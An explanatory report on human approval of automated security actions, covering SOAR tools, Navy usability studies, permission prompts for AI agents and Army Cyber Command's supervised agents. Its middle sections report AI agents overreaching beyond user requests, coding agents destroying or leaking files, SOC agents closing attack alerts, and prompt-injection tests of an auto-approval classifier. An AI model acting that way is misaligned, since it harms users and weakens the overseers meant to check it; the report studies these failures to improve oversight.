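*Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation*, a tutorial from the vendor LimaCharlie, shows how to require an analyst's approval before isolating a computer running Mimikatz, a tool the HSE intruders used. The software limits approval requests to one per machine per hour. This spares analysts repeated requests, but if they don't respond within ten minutes, they may not get another request about that machine for 50 minutes.

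In each of these designs, the software does not contain the attack if no one responds. This helps an intruder who strikes at night, when centers have fewer staff. But it also protects the network if the proposed action is itself harmful, for example because an attacker has manipulated the software that proposed it.

A center should also distinguish unanswered requests from refused ones, since a refusal suggests that somebody considered the request. In *How to Separate Timeout and Decline Flows in Approval Links?*, LazyBean (2025) asked users of Google's security software for help because a playbook for blocking addresses treated the two the same way. *Creating a playbook with approval links and timeout handling*, a guide on the same forum, shows how to give each outcome its own branch.

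Long waits can also cause technical problems. In the Splunk forum thread *Why are we experiencing this Error "authentication failure on Phantom 4.10"?*, the user mrzn described leaving questions open for up to four days, which caused errors once a playbook had run longer than the software's limit on inactive sessions. Another user advised against such long waits because every waiting playbook ties up computing resources. This is one customer's experience and does not show how long requests usually wait.

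### Which actions wait in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects individual computers, investigates some alerts automatically and can then remove what it finds. A customer chooses how much of this needs approval. CIAOPS's *Defender for Endpoint remediation levels* (2022) lists the five levels:

- No automated response.
- Approval for files in any folder.
- Approval for files outside temporary folders.
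- Approval for files in core folders.
- Full automation.

The three middle levels depend on a file's location, which is a rough guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Removing a system file by mistake could stop a computer from working, while removing a temporary file rarely matters. The location is a much weaker guide to whether the software is right that the file is malicious.

Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends full automation, which has been the default since August 16, 2020 for new customers who have not divided their computers into groups with separate settings. Microsoft sells the software and has an interest in presenting it as reliable, but removing a single file is also a limited action, like the temporary blocks at NCSA. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* advises against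 the lowest automation level, at which the software does not investigate automatically and so proposes nothing for people to approve.

Proposals that need approval go to a list called the Action center. In *View and manage actions in the Action center*, Microsoft urges customers to approve or reject them as soon as possible. A long list of pending actions would resemble the alert queue, and people might clear it with the same shortcuts.

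There seem to be no published figures on how often people approve requests in these products, how long they take, or how many requests expire. The deadlines in the documentation are settings, so they do not show how quickly anyone responds. Security centers should be able to collect these figures, since the software has to record each decision to act on it.

### The Navy's contest for SOAR software

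The Navy funded a contest with a $750,000 prize to help it decide which SOAR tool, if any, to use in its security centers. Oak Ridge ran the contest in two phases. *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (Norem, Rice and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, in which Navy operators rated 11 tools after watching videos made by the vendors. The researchers calculated that they needed 59 people to compare the tools reliably, but only 19 took part (a later paper reports 18). The ratings also correlated with the quality of the videos.

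Six tools went on to a hands-on test, which Bridges and colleagues report. Of the 24 participants, 21 came from four Navy security centers and three were laboratory staff who also helped run the study. The participants' experience ranged from five months to 21 years, and nine had never used SOAR software.

The researchers built a network of about 50 virtual machines with a full set of security tools, which recorded about 100,000 events an hour. Each vendor had 13 working days to prepare its tool, including seven on the network. Participants logged in remotely and followed written instructions for five kinds of task.

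| Task | What participants did | Usual time without SOAR |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion alerts | Decided whether an alert was real and listed the affected computers | About an hour |
| Malware triage | Looked up a file's score on the website VirusTotal and labeled it benign, suspicious or malicious | About 15 minutes |
| Malware investigation | Ran a suspicious file in an isolated test system and reported the result | Not reported |
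| Address report | Examined recorded traffic for one computer and wrote a report in a fixed format | At least an hour |
| Sharing | Passed a finished report to a colleague at another center | No equivalent |

In each of the study's 68 tests, one person used one SOAR tool or, in six cases, none. A script recorded the active window every second, and the researchers used this record to calculate how long each investigation took and how often the participant switched windows. Switching is a rough measure of how much a person has to keep in mind. The researchers also scored each investigation's ticket for accuracy and completeness.

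### Faster investigations and worse records

Bridges and colleagues compared the six tools with working without one.

| Measure | Result with SOAR tools |
|---|---|
| Time per investigation | Four clearly faster, two about the same |
| Window switches | Four had fewer, two about the same |
| Ticket accuracy and completeness | All six worse |
| Tone of interview answers | All six more positive |
| Questionnaire ratings | Two lower |

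The paper converts every measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and shows each tool's averages as shades on a chart, so it does not give the average time saved in minutes or the ticket scores as percentages. The clearest figure in ordinary units is for malware triage, which fell from about 15 minutes to almost nothing because the tools could automate the entire sequence. The tools generally saved time even when an investigation needed the same number of window switches, and tools that the vendors had configured well saved more.

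These comparisons rest on few tests. Only six were done without a SOAR tool. Of the 62 done with one, 18 were by three senior analysts who each tried all six tools, but the researchers could not record those analysts' times or window switches. That leaves at most 44 timed tests across the six tools.

The decline in ticket quality was consistent. Without SOAR software, participants followed the instructions step by step and filled in every field themselves. The tools filled in many fields, but some completed a field in one investigation and left it blank in another. More experienced participants did not produce more complete tickets.

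Bridges and colleagues suggest that analysts trusted the tools to fill in the tickets, which would be a form of automation bias. But some participants may have had no chance to correct the tickets. One complained that too much was automatic and said people needed to review tickets before closing them. The researchers did not record whether participants read the fields the tools had completed, so poor configuration may explain much of the decline.

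A poor ticket also does not prove a wrong verdict, because an analyst could correctly identify an attack and leave half the form blank. But the result matters for approval, because an approval prompt is a form that software has filled in. If the prompt's author left out an important fact, or the software failed to retrieve it, the approver may not notice.

### Liking a tool and performing well with it

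People who rated a tool highly tended to do slightly worse with it. Bridges and colleagues grouped 75 measurements into 25 categories and calculated the correlation between each pair of categories. Questionnaire ratings and interview comments mostly rose and fell together, as did speed, window switches and ticket quality. The correlations between these two sets of measurements were slightly negative.

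Participants using Tool 2 finished fastest and switched windows least, but gave it middling ratings. Several praised its automation, while others worried that it automated too much. Tool 5 had by far the best ratings, but the tickets made with it were much worse, and it was mediocre on time and window switches. People may like a tool for its attractive screens or a useful feature, but neither guarantees quick or thorough work.

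The negative link is too weak to show that liking a tool makes people perform worse. With 68 tests, a correlation between two categories would have to be at least about 0.24 above or below zero to be statistically significant, even with complete data. About 31% of the data was missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with simulated values based on similar tests. Most of the confidence intervals they show for these pairs of categories were largely below zero, but only some were entirely below it. Much of the pattern could also have come from just two of the six tools.

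The researchers' score adjustments may also have hidden a positive link between liking a tool and doing well with it. They corrected the ratings for how generous each person was, but could not correct the performance scores for how skilled each person was, because most people had tried only two or three tools. Differences in skill would therefore make any such link harder to detect.

Even so, the study gives no reason to assume that a tool analysts like helps them perform better. If a center asked its staff whether an approval gate worked well, their answers might reflect how little it interrupted them.

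### What the senior analysts wanted

Before the test, Navy analysts named automation as the feature they most wanted, but several were more cautious after using the tools. One participant wanted "a double check option, in case there was an automation error." The senior analysts warned that SOAR tools can automate too much. They preferred a semiautomated process in which the software gathers information and speeds up routine work, but prompts the analyst to complete the steps that need human attention.

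That preference is in effect a recommendation for approval gates. It deserves some weight because the three senior analysts had tried every tool, but it is still an opinion. The study did not compare the same tool with and without a gate, and it has no times for the senior analysts' own work, so it cannot show whether waiting for human approval prevented mistakes or how much it slowed the response.

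### Losing the internet connection

The researchers also disconnected the network from the internet and tried to start each tool's malware investigation playbook. Only one tool completed the playbook and warned which searches had failed. Three stalled partway, one of them without an error message. A cloud-based tool could not start. The sixth ran to the end and gave an incorrect result.

That sixth case is the most dangerous for an approver, who can see that something is wrong when a playbook stalls but may go ahead and decide when it finishes. The failure is especially relevant to ships and other military sites with unreliable connections. When the researchers restored an interrupted connection in a separate test, five of the six tools recovered the events they had missed.

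### Six analysts and two machine-learning tools

Oak Ridge had run a smaller study for the Navy before the SOAR contest. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six analysts from Navy security centers use two tools on a test network with about 1,000 addresses. In each 75-minute session, the researchers infected a computer, searched for others, stole administrator credentials, moved to another machine and copied data out. The analysts thought aloud as they tried to work out what was happening.

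One tool was a commercial malware detector whose name the researchers could not disclose. It scored files from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious). The other, Situ, scored network traffic by how unusual it was. Three of the researchers had co-written the paper that presented Situ.

| | Malware detector | Situ |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score out of 100 (68 is average) | 56.7 | 65.4 |
| Malicious actions found per analyst | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
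| Share of an analyst's conclusions that were wrong, mean | 28% | 57% |

A wrong conclusion here means that the analyst mistook harmless activity for an attack, so the analysts' average precision was 72% with the malware detector and 43% with Situ. The difference is partly because the tasks differed. An analyst could do well with the malware detector simply by reporting the files it flagged, while Situ's users had to decide which unusual traffic was malicious.

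Many analysts did not understand what the scores meant. Some treated unusual activity as malicious, and only one of the six claimed to understand how Situ calculated its scores, although the researchers had explained this beforehand. The malware detector also gave a confidence level with each score, but it was always 100%, which led one analyst to ask, "Why trust this score?" The suspicion was reasonable, since a constant confidence level can't help analysts tell strong cases from weak ones.

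Oesch and colleagues found no link between experience and performance. An analyst with two months in the job did as well with Situ as one with five years, and better than one with eight. But with only six people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from experience. The analysts commented more positively on Situ than on the other tool, even though they drew more wrong conclusions with it, and nearly all were willing to use both at work.

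### No miss rate for containment

Neither Oak Ridge study tested whether people can spot a containment action that they should refuse. In the 2020 study, the analysts looked for attacks but did not approve any actions. The paper also gives no miss rate for detecting attacks, because it does not report how many of the malicious actions each tool could have revealed.

The SOAR study came closer in its malware triage task, in which the software quarantined the file before the analyst saw it. The analyst then labeled the file by its VirusTotal score and told the protective software what to do with it. But one of each participant's two files was always suspicious, and the instructions specified how to choose a label. The researchers did not plant harmful proposals or report how often anyone chose the wrong response. They also presented one file at a time, and they acknowledge that real analysts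 often face too many to investigate by hand.

No published study appears to give a miss rate for people approving containment actions in a security center. The experiments by Layman and Roden and by Rosso and colleagues measured how many attacks people missed, which is a different mistake from approving the wrong action. A person can recognize an attack and still approve isolating the wrong server, or miss an attack and still correctly refuse to shut down a healthy one.

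The researchers could have run such an experiment on Oak Ridge's test network. They could have given each of the 24 participants 40 proposed actions, four of them harmful, such as isolating a healthy server or blocking a supplier's address. That would have produced 96 decisions on harmful actions, enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. They could also have recorded how long people took and how many requests expired. But harmful proposals would have been far more common than in practice, so participants might have missed a smaller share of them than they would at work.

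A center could also estimate its operators' miss rate from its own records, which would be easier than rechecking closed alerts. If an operator wrongly approves disabling an account or isolating a server, somebody usually loses access and complains. The center could investigate the proposals its operators refused, count the ones that would have done harm, and compare that number with the number of wrong approvals. This works only when the harm is visible. Nobody would complain if an operator approved an AI agent's proposal to delete logs that an intruder wanted to erase.

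## People checking the proposals of AI systems

Researchers have begun to study people who check AI systems in two jobs that resemble approving containment. In some security centers, a language model investigates an alert and recommends a verdict, which an analyst accepts or rejects. In software development, an AI agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, stopping to ask permission before some of these actions. These permission prompts are the closest equivalent to an approval gate for an AI agent that researchers have measured, though the people who answer them are mostly programmers and paid volunteers.

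### When the AI gives its verdict first

Suppose an AI tool investigates the sign-ins from Leeds and Singapore, reports that the employee was probably using a VPN and recommends closing the alert. The analyst can agree in seconds and will usually be right. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

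Counting how often analysts agree with an AI tool does not show how often relying on it causes mistakes. An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers need alerts with known answers and a comparison with analysts who work without the tool.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the use of an AI assistant in a working SOC. The researchers could not treat the analysts' agreement as evidence that the assistant was accurate, because its reasoning had influenced them. The analysts also chose which alerts to bring to it, and the team changed the underlying model partway through. The study is therefore good evidence about how analysts use such an assistant, but it can't show how many wrong verdicts they accepted.

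*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which people triaged real and harmless alerts with AI recommendations and four styles of explanation. The software logged each time a participant changed an initial judgment after reading an explanation. Such a change is an improvement if the AI is right but may be automation bias if the AI is wrong, so the number of changes alone does not measure the bias.

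*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) simulated analysts who see a detector's confidence that an alert is malicious. It assumed that missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing the alert has an expected loss of 10*p* and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so an analyst should escalate whenever *p* is above 1/11, about 9%.

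With one detector, simulated analysts who escalated at 50% confidence missed 23,693 attacks. Those who escalated only at 70% missed 32,490, and those who followed the 9% rule, with the detector's scores corrected for overconfidence, missed 2,286. False alarms rose from 12,959 at the 50% threshold to 20,396 under the 9% rule. The simulation shows the effect of changing the threshold, but not that a misleading score would lead a real analyst to demand 70% confidence, because the researchers built that behavior into it.

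Chowdhury and Tanvir also describe an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners, which they leave to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. Parts of the description are in the past tense, as if the experiment had taken place.

The Oak Ridge study of six Navy analysts counted wrong conclusions, but only about harmless activity, and it had no comparison group without the tools. There seems to be no published figure for how often working analysts accept an AI tool's mistaken advice to close an alert.

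### What a filter hides

Some tools close alerts themselves, so analysts see only the ones the tools escalate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this by replaying four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack. The agents judged 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. No human analysts took part.

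The researchers first tried five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning, which missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. They then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The reported rates imply the following counts.

| | Best of the five existing approaches | New system |
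|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent to analysts | 135 | 230 |
| Attack alerts among them | 134 | 218 |
| Attack alerts closed by the tool | 91 | 7 |

Analysts working with the best existing approach would have had good reason to trust it, since only one of the 135 alerts it sent them was harmless, a precision of 99%. They could not have learned from their queue that it had also closed 91 attack alerts, a miss rate of 40%.

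Rechecking a sample of closed alerts could easily miss such mistakes. The new system closed 1,017 alerts, including seven from the attack, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of those seven about half the time.

The agents' mistakes followed a pattern that a human checker could look for. When an agent's searches found no related activity, four of the five existing approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One approach corrected 16 wrong verdicts this way but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary might not notice that "no suspicious activity found" resulted from a poor search.

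The new system's miss rate of 3% probably makes it look better than it is. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test is much weaker evidence of how well the system detects quiet attacks, such as the misuse of stolen accounts at NCSA.

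Real queues also contain far fewer attacks. The new system wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. If it did the same at NCSA, where 13,764 alerts a day were left for people, it would send them about 160 harmless alerts a day and at most two real attacks. Nine people could investigate that many properly, which would be a big improvement. But they would still be looking for a rare attack, and each harmless alert would come with an AI system's argument that it was dangerous.

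Mitchell and colleagues worry that, over time, SOC analysts who no longer investigate routine alerts might lose the knowledge of normal activity that they need to catch the filter's mistakes. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The concern is plausible, but they base it on research into other kinds of work.

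### Three ways to give an agent permission

A permission prompt is closer to an approval gate than an alert verdict is, because it concerns an action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping.

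The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automated review.** An AI model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant.
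- **The user's own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
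| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant proposed an action, which they then usually approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported a strong sense of control.

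After adjustment for the mix of actions, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, a statistically significant difference. The difference of about 15 points between the group with rules and automated review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the results from the original sample were similar.

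It is unclear why these participants approved more. They saw prompts only in categories they had set to "ask," and people who strongly objected to a kind of action had often already set it to "never." That can explain part of the higher approval rate, but not why the group blocked less overreach in total. Some may have felt that writing rules had already taken care of the risk.

The results for automated review suggest that removing harmless prompts is not enough to make people more careful. Although the review raised the share of prompts that involved overreach from 39% to 70%, participants who had it approved slightly more of the overreach than those who saw every action. But the session covered only 18 actions, probably too few for the extra prompts to tire anyone, and removing prompts might matter more over hundreds of actions.

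Overreach in this experiment also wasn't always harmful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveler might welcome. A better sign of carelessness is that people sometimes contradicted themselves. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take. The purchases and messages were not real, though, and people might have taken more care with their own money.

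### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users then switched off all permission prompts. In auto mode, an AI classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, based on whether it judges them dangerous.

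When Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026, it reported that users had been approving 97% of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, says that manual review can become habitual, but also that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

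If most commands are safe, careful users should approve most of them. Let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *r* the share of harmless prompts that users refuse. Then:

Share approved = (1 − *h*) × (1 − *r*) + *h* × *m*

If one in 1,000 prompts is for a harmful command, a user who catches every harmful command and one who catches none will differ in approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, provided they treat harmless commands alike. The 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with almost any miss rate. The rise from 93% does not show that users miss more harmful commands either, since the agent may have improved or Anthropic may have changed which commands require a prompt.

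A much more informative test used 1,053 commands known to be dangerous. According to a summary by Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's own study blocked only 143 of them (14%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue with AI agents in this literature, but the figures warrant some caution. Anthropic reported them while explaining why it had replaced human approval with its own product, and testers may care less than users about what happens to a computer. A decline within one session could also come from lost vigilance rather than approval fatigue.

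The classifier's record has skeptics too. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of the newest Claude models in auto mode. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem but has predicted a disaster involving coding agents. If repeated attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the test amounts to about 72 independent attempts, which rules out only a success rate above roughly 4% for the kinds of attacks tested.

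Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. This may be right, but a plan also gives users much more to disagree with than a single command does. A user might reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while a command to list the files in a folder is hardly ever worth refusing.

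Studies of code review provide evidence about habits over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each checked at least ten pieces of code from AI agents, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. Reviewers might reasonably approve more as they learn which agents to trust, so rising approval is weaker evidence of carelessness than missed errors would be. Code reviewers also have time to reject finished code, whereas a command can do damage immediately.

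### Prompts that do not show what will happen

Careful reading helps only if the approval prompt contains the information the reader needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and concludes that most prompts in commercial products show a command on a single line with little context. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

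*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had destroyed or leaked files, or could have done so. In some, agents had wiped entire drives. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover what was lost, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent.

The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking, typically because the user had turned on "YOLO mode," short for "you only live once." In 31, the prompt had not made the effect of the command clear. A few reports fell into both groups. Most of the 105 cases therefore did not involve a misread prompt, because the agent did not have to ask. Fatigue may still explain why users turned off the prompts, since an agent can ask for approval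 hundreds of times in a session.

The reports, like inquiries into breaches, cannot show how often approval fails, because people rarely report an approval prompt that worked. An AI agent labeled the reports and the researchers reviewed its work, so the classification also involved some judgment.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. Their software, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them, and interrupts only when the agent tries to open sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user. The user still has to notice the damage in the final list of changes. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some effects, such as a leaked password, are irreversible.

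### What prompts stop

In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 142 of 238 overreaching actions but only about 22 of 374 requested ones, a miss rate of 40% and a precision of 87%. The action they refused most often was a public post saying that the user was traveling, which 27 of 34 refused. The result shows that people can separate good proposals from bad ones when the prompts describe the actions in plain language and there are only 18 to answer. Participants took about eight seconds per prompt.

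Overreach was common in that simulated day, so the results don't show how well people do when it is rare. Even so, Yan provides the best available evidence that approval prompts can work at all.

Programmers also report setting firm limits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

| Practice | Share of the 107 |
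|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 77% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never grant full administrator access | 56% |

One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, which usually holds the operating system, even though it was working in a confined environment. The interviewee questions such requests and, when a deletion is justified, prefers to do it by hand. Another said that answering prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

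These answers suggest that many people pay more attention to riskier requests, skimming requests to read a file and stopping at requests to delete one. This is sensible if the prompt shows which kind of request it is. But the figures are self-reported, and respondents probably overestimate their care. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and social media, so people particularly interested in the subject may be overrepresented. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may approve because they are tired rather than satisfied.

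Approval prompts did some good in Anthropic's test, where testers stopped 143 dangerous commands that would otherwise have run. However, prompts would add little to a good classifier. If the testers had judged only the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and had caught 13.6% of those too, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89% to about 90.5%. People might do better on those commands if their mistakes differed from the classifier's, or worse if the commands it missed were the hardest to recognize.

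Users can also control an agent by stopping it while it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. Someone who follows the work as a whole may notice a mistake that they would miss when answering separate prompts. Interrupting works for programming, where a mistake may take several steps and the user can often restore an earlier version of the code. It would help less with an agent that disconnects a server in a single step.

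## Military cyber operators and the AI agents they supervise

The people in those studies answered prompts on their own computers or in a simulation. US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, now has soldiers and civilians supervising AI agents on part of the Defense Department's live network. Nearly all public information about this work comes from speeches, press releases and contract documents, and independent researchers don't seem to have studied it.

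### Agents in human jobs

The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build the agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* describes a group of eight to ten people building agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or host analyst (a specialist who examines individual computers). By October, the task force had "mapped out" agents for an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that hunts for intruders and defends networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that the agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and that people then let them into the Army's part of the live network "over time," according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). He did not say how many agents had moved to the live network.

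In August, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the network every day. Some of these may be units of people, so there could be fewer than 17 teams of agents.

The command trains each agent for a job that a person also does. TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that an agent must pass the command's job qualification before it receives a mission, and that staff correct and retrain it when it makes a mistake. The qualification can show that an agent does the job well on ordinary material, but not necessarily how it responds to a prompt injection, which has no close equivalent in testing a person.

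Eubank said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point." He has also described correcting their mistakes, so straying presumably means something worse than an ordinary error. He did not say how many tasks the agents have completed, and how reassuring their record is depends on that number. If no agent has strayed in *n* independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of straying is about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 tasks and 0.03% for 10,000. This limit applies only to tasks like those the agents have already done.

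Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost, so published tests of well-known AI models are of little use for judging these agents.

### Checking work that arrives faster than people can do it

The agents report to people at least once a day, and people review an agent's output before giving it another task. "The humans are checking their work," Eubank said at the Army's annual conference in October, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology.

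The amount of work to check may be very large. Ceder, a reporter at *Military Times*, relays Eubank's claim that an agent finished in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so a person who checked the agent's work by redoing it could cover less than 2% of it in two days. Checking can be much quicker than doing the work, for example when the checker only has to confirm one suspicious sign-in that the agent found. Checking that the agent has not overlooked anything is much harder, because the checker has to search the same data. Eubank did not say what the work was or how anyone checked it.

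A board within the command decides whether an agent may go on to do a task without supervision. The board presumably relies on the agent's record, which in turn depends on how many mistakes the checkers notice:

Recorded error rate = true error rate × (1 − checkers' miss rate)

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong. If the checkers catch every mistake, the board sees a 2% error rate. If they miss 40% of the mistakes, as the volunteers who approved every action in Yan's experiment did, the board sees 1.2%. Careless checking would make an agent look ready for independence sooner. The command could avoid this by having a second team recheck a sample of the work, or by giving agents test tasks with known answers, as Rosso and colleagues did with planted attacks. Officials have not said whether it does either.

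### What an 87% detection rate leaves out

The Army already uses AI to detect attacks. Its main tool, Panoptic Junction, grew out of a 2023 order from Eubank's predecessor, Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, to find work that the command could automate. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an account published by the Army, explains that the tool learns how a system is built, combines this with intelligence about attackers to find the system's weakest points, and directs monitoring tools to watch those points.

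DefenseScoop reports that its developers wanted to detect "living off the land," in which an intruder uses legitimate tools already on the system. This leaves little or no malware for antivirus software to find, and an administrator might run the same commands for good reasons. Many alerts about such activity are therefore likely to be benign triggers.

Roman reports that the prototype had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army, put the rate at roughly 90% in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, which relays a *National Defense* magazine report. Neither account defines success, but the figures probably mean that the tool detects about nine in ten malicious actions.

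Even on that reading, the figure does not show how much work the tool creates for its operators, which depends mostly on how often it flags harmless activity. The table shows the effect in the earlier example of one million events, 100 of them from attacks. It assumes that the tool catches 87 of those 100 and that an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Eight-hour shifts needed |
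|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 87 | 100 | 47% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 87 | 1,000 | 8% | 23 |
| 1% | 87 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 210 |

The Army's figure is compatible with every row. An improvement from 87% to 90% would add three real alerts and leave the number of false ones unchanged. The rate also depends on how hard the attacks in the test were to detect, and the Army has not described them. A tool that does very well against common malware could still do badly against an intruder who uses an administrator's software.

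In 2025, the Army moved the tool into a 12-month pilot. DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* reports that the pilot involved US Cyber Command, the headquarters for all the services' cyber forces. Pugh's rough figure seems to be the only result made public since then.

### Project Griffin

Panoptic Junction finds threats, and Project Griffin is supposed to do something about them. Pugh said the aim was that a "human operator doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly." In August 2026, the Army asked companies to propose a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON would work as follows:

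1. It takes in alerts from many security tools in near real time.
2. It decides which alerts are real threats and which are false positives.
3. If the activity meets a set threshold, it uses existing security tools to respond, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic.
4. It opens or updates a ticket for every action.

In most security centers, a junior analyst decides whether an alert is real, and a person often approves the action taken in response. IRON could make that decision and take the action itself, so a single mistake about whether an alert is real could lead directly to a wrong action.

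The Army asked for several controls to limit the damage. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* lists "confidence thresholds" that administrators can adjust and audit, a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions within seconds at the higher response levels, and an "undo" function. For now, the system would have seven kinds of response, from temporary firewall blocks to patching software flaws.

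Each control depends on something the public documents leave unclear. A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence scores are accurate, unlike those of the malware detector in the Oak Ridge study, which always reported 100% confidence. An undo function can reconnect a server, but it can't recover the hours a unit spent without that server. A kill switch for pending actions suggests that some actions will wait briefly and then go ahead unless somebody objects. If so, an action would proceed when nobody responded, whereas the commercial approval gates described earlier block an action until somebody approves it. That would help against an attack at night, but it would also let a harmful action through when nobody was watching. The solicitation might refer to something else, such as a queue of actions that have not yet started.

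The Army received 108 proposals, narrowed them to ten companies and chose two. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) identifies them as Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an IT company. Their pilot is worth a combined $2.6 million. World Wide Technology is working with the company Crogl to connect AI agents with the tools and data that cyber teams use. Pugh had expected to announce the awards on October 16, but the announcement came late in the month.

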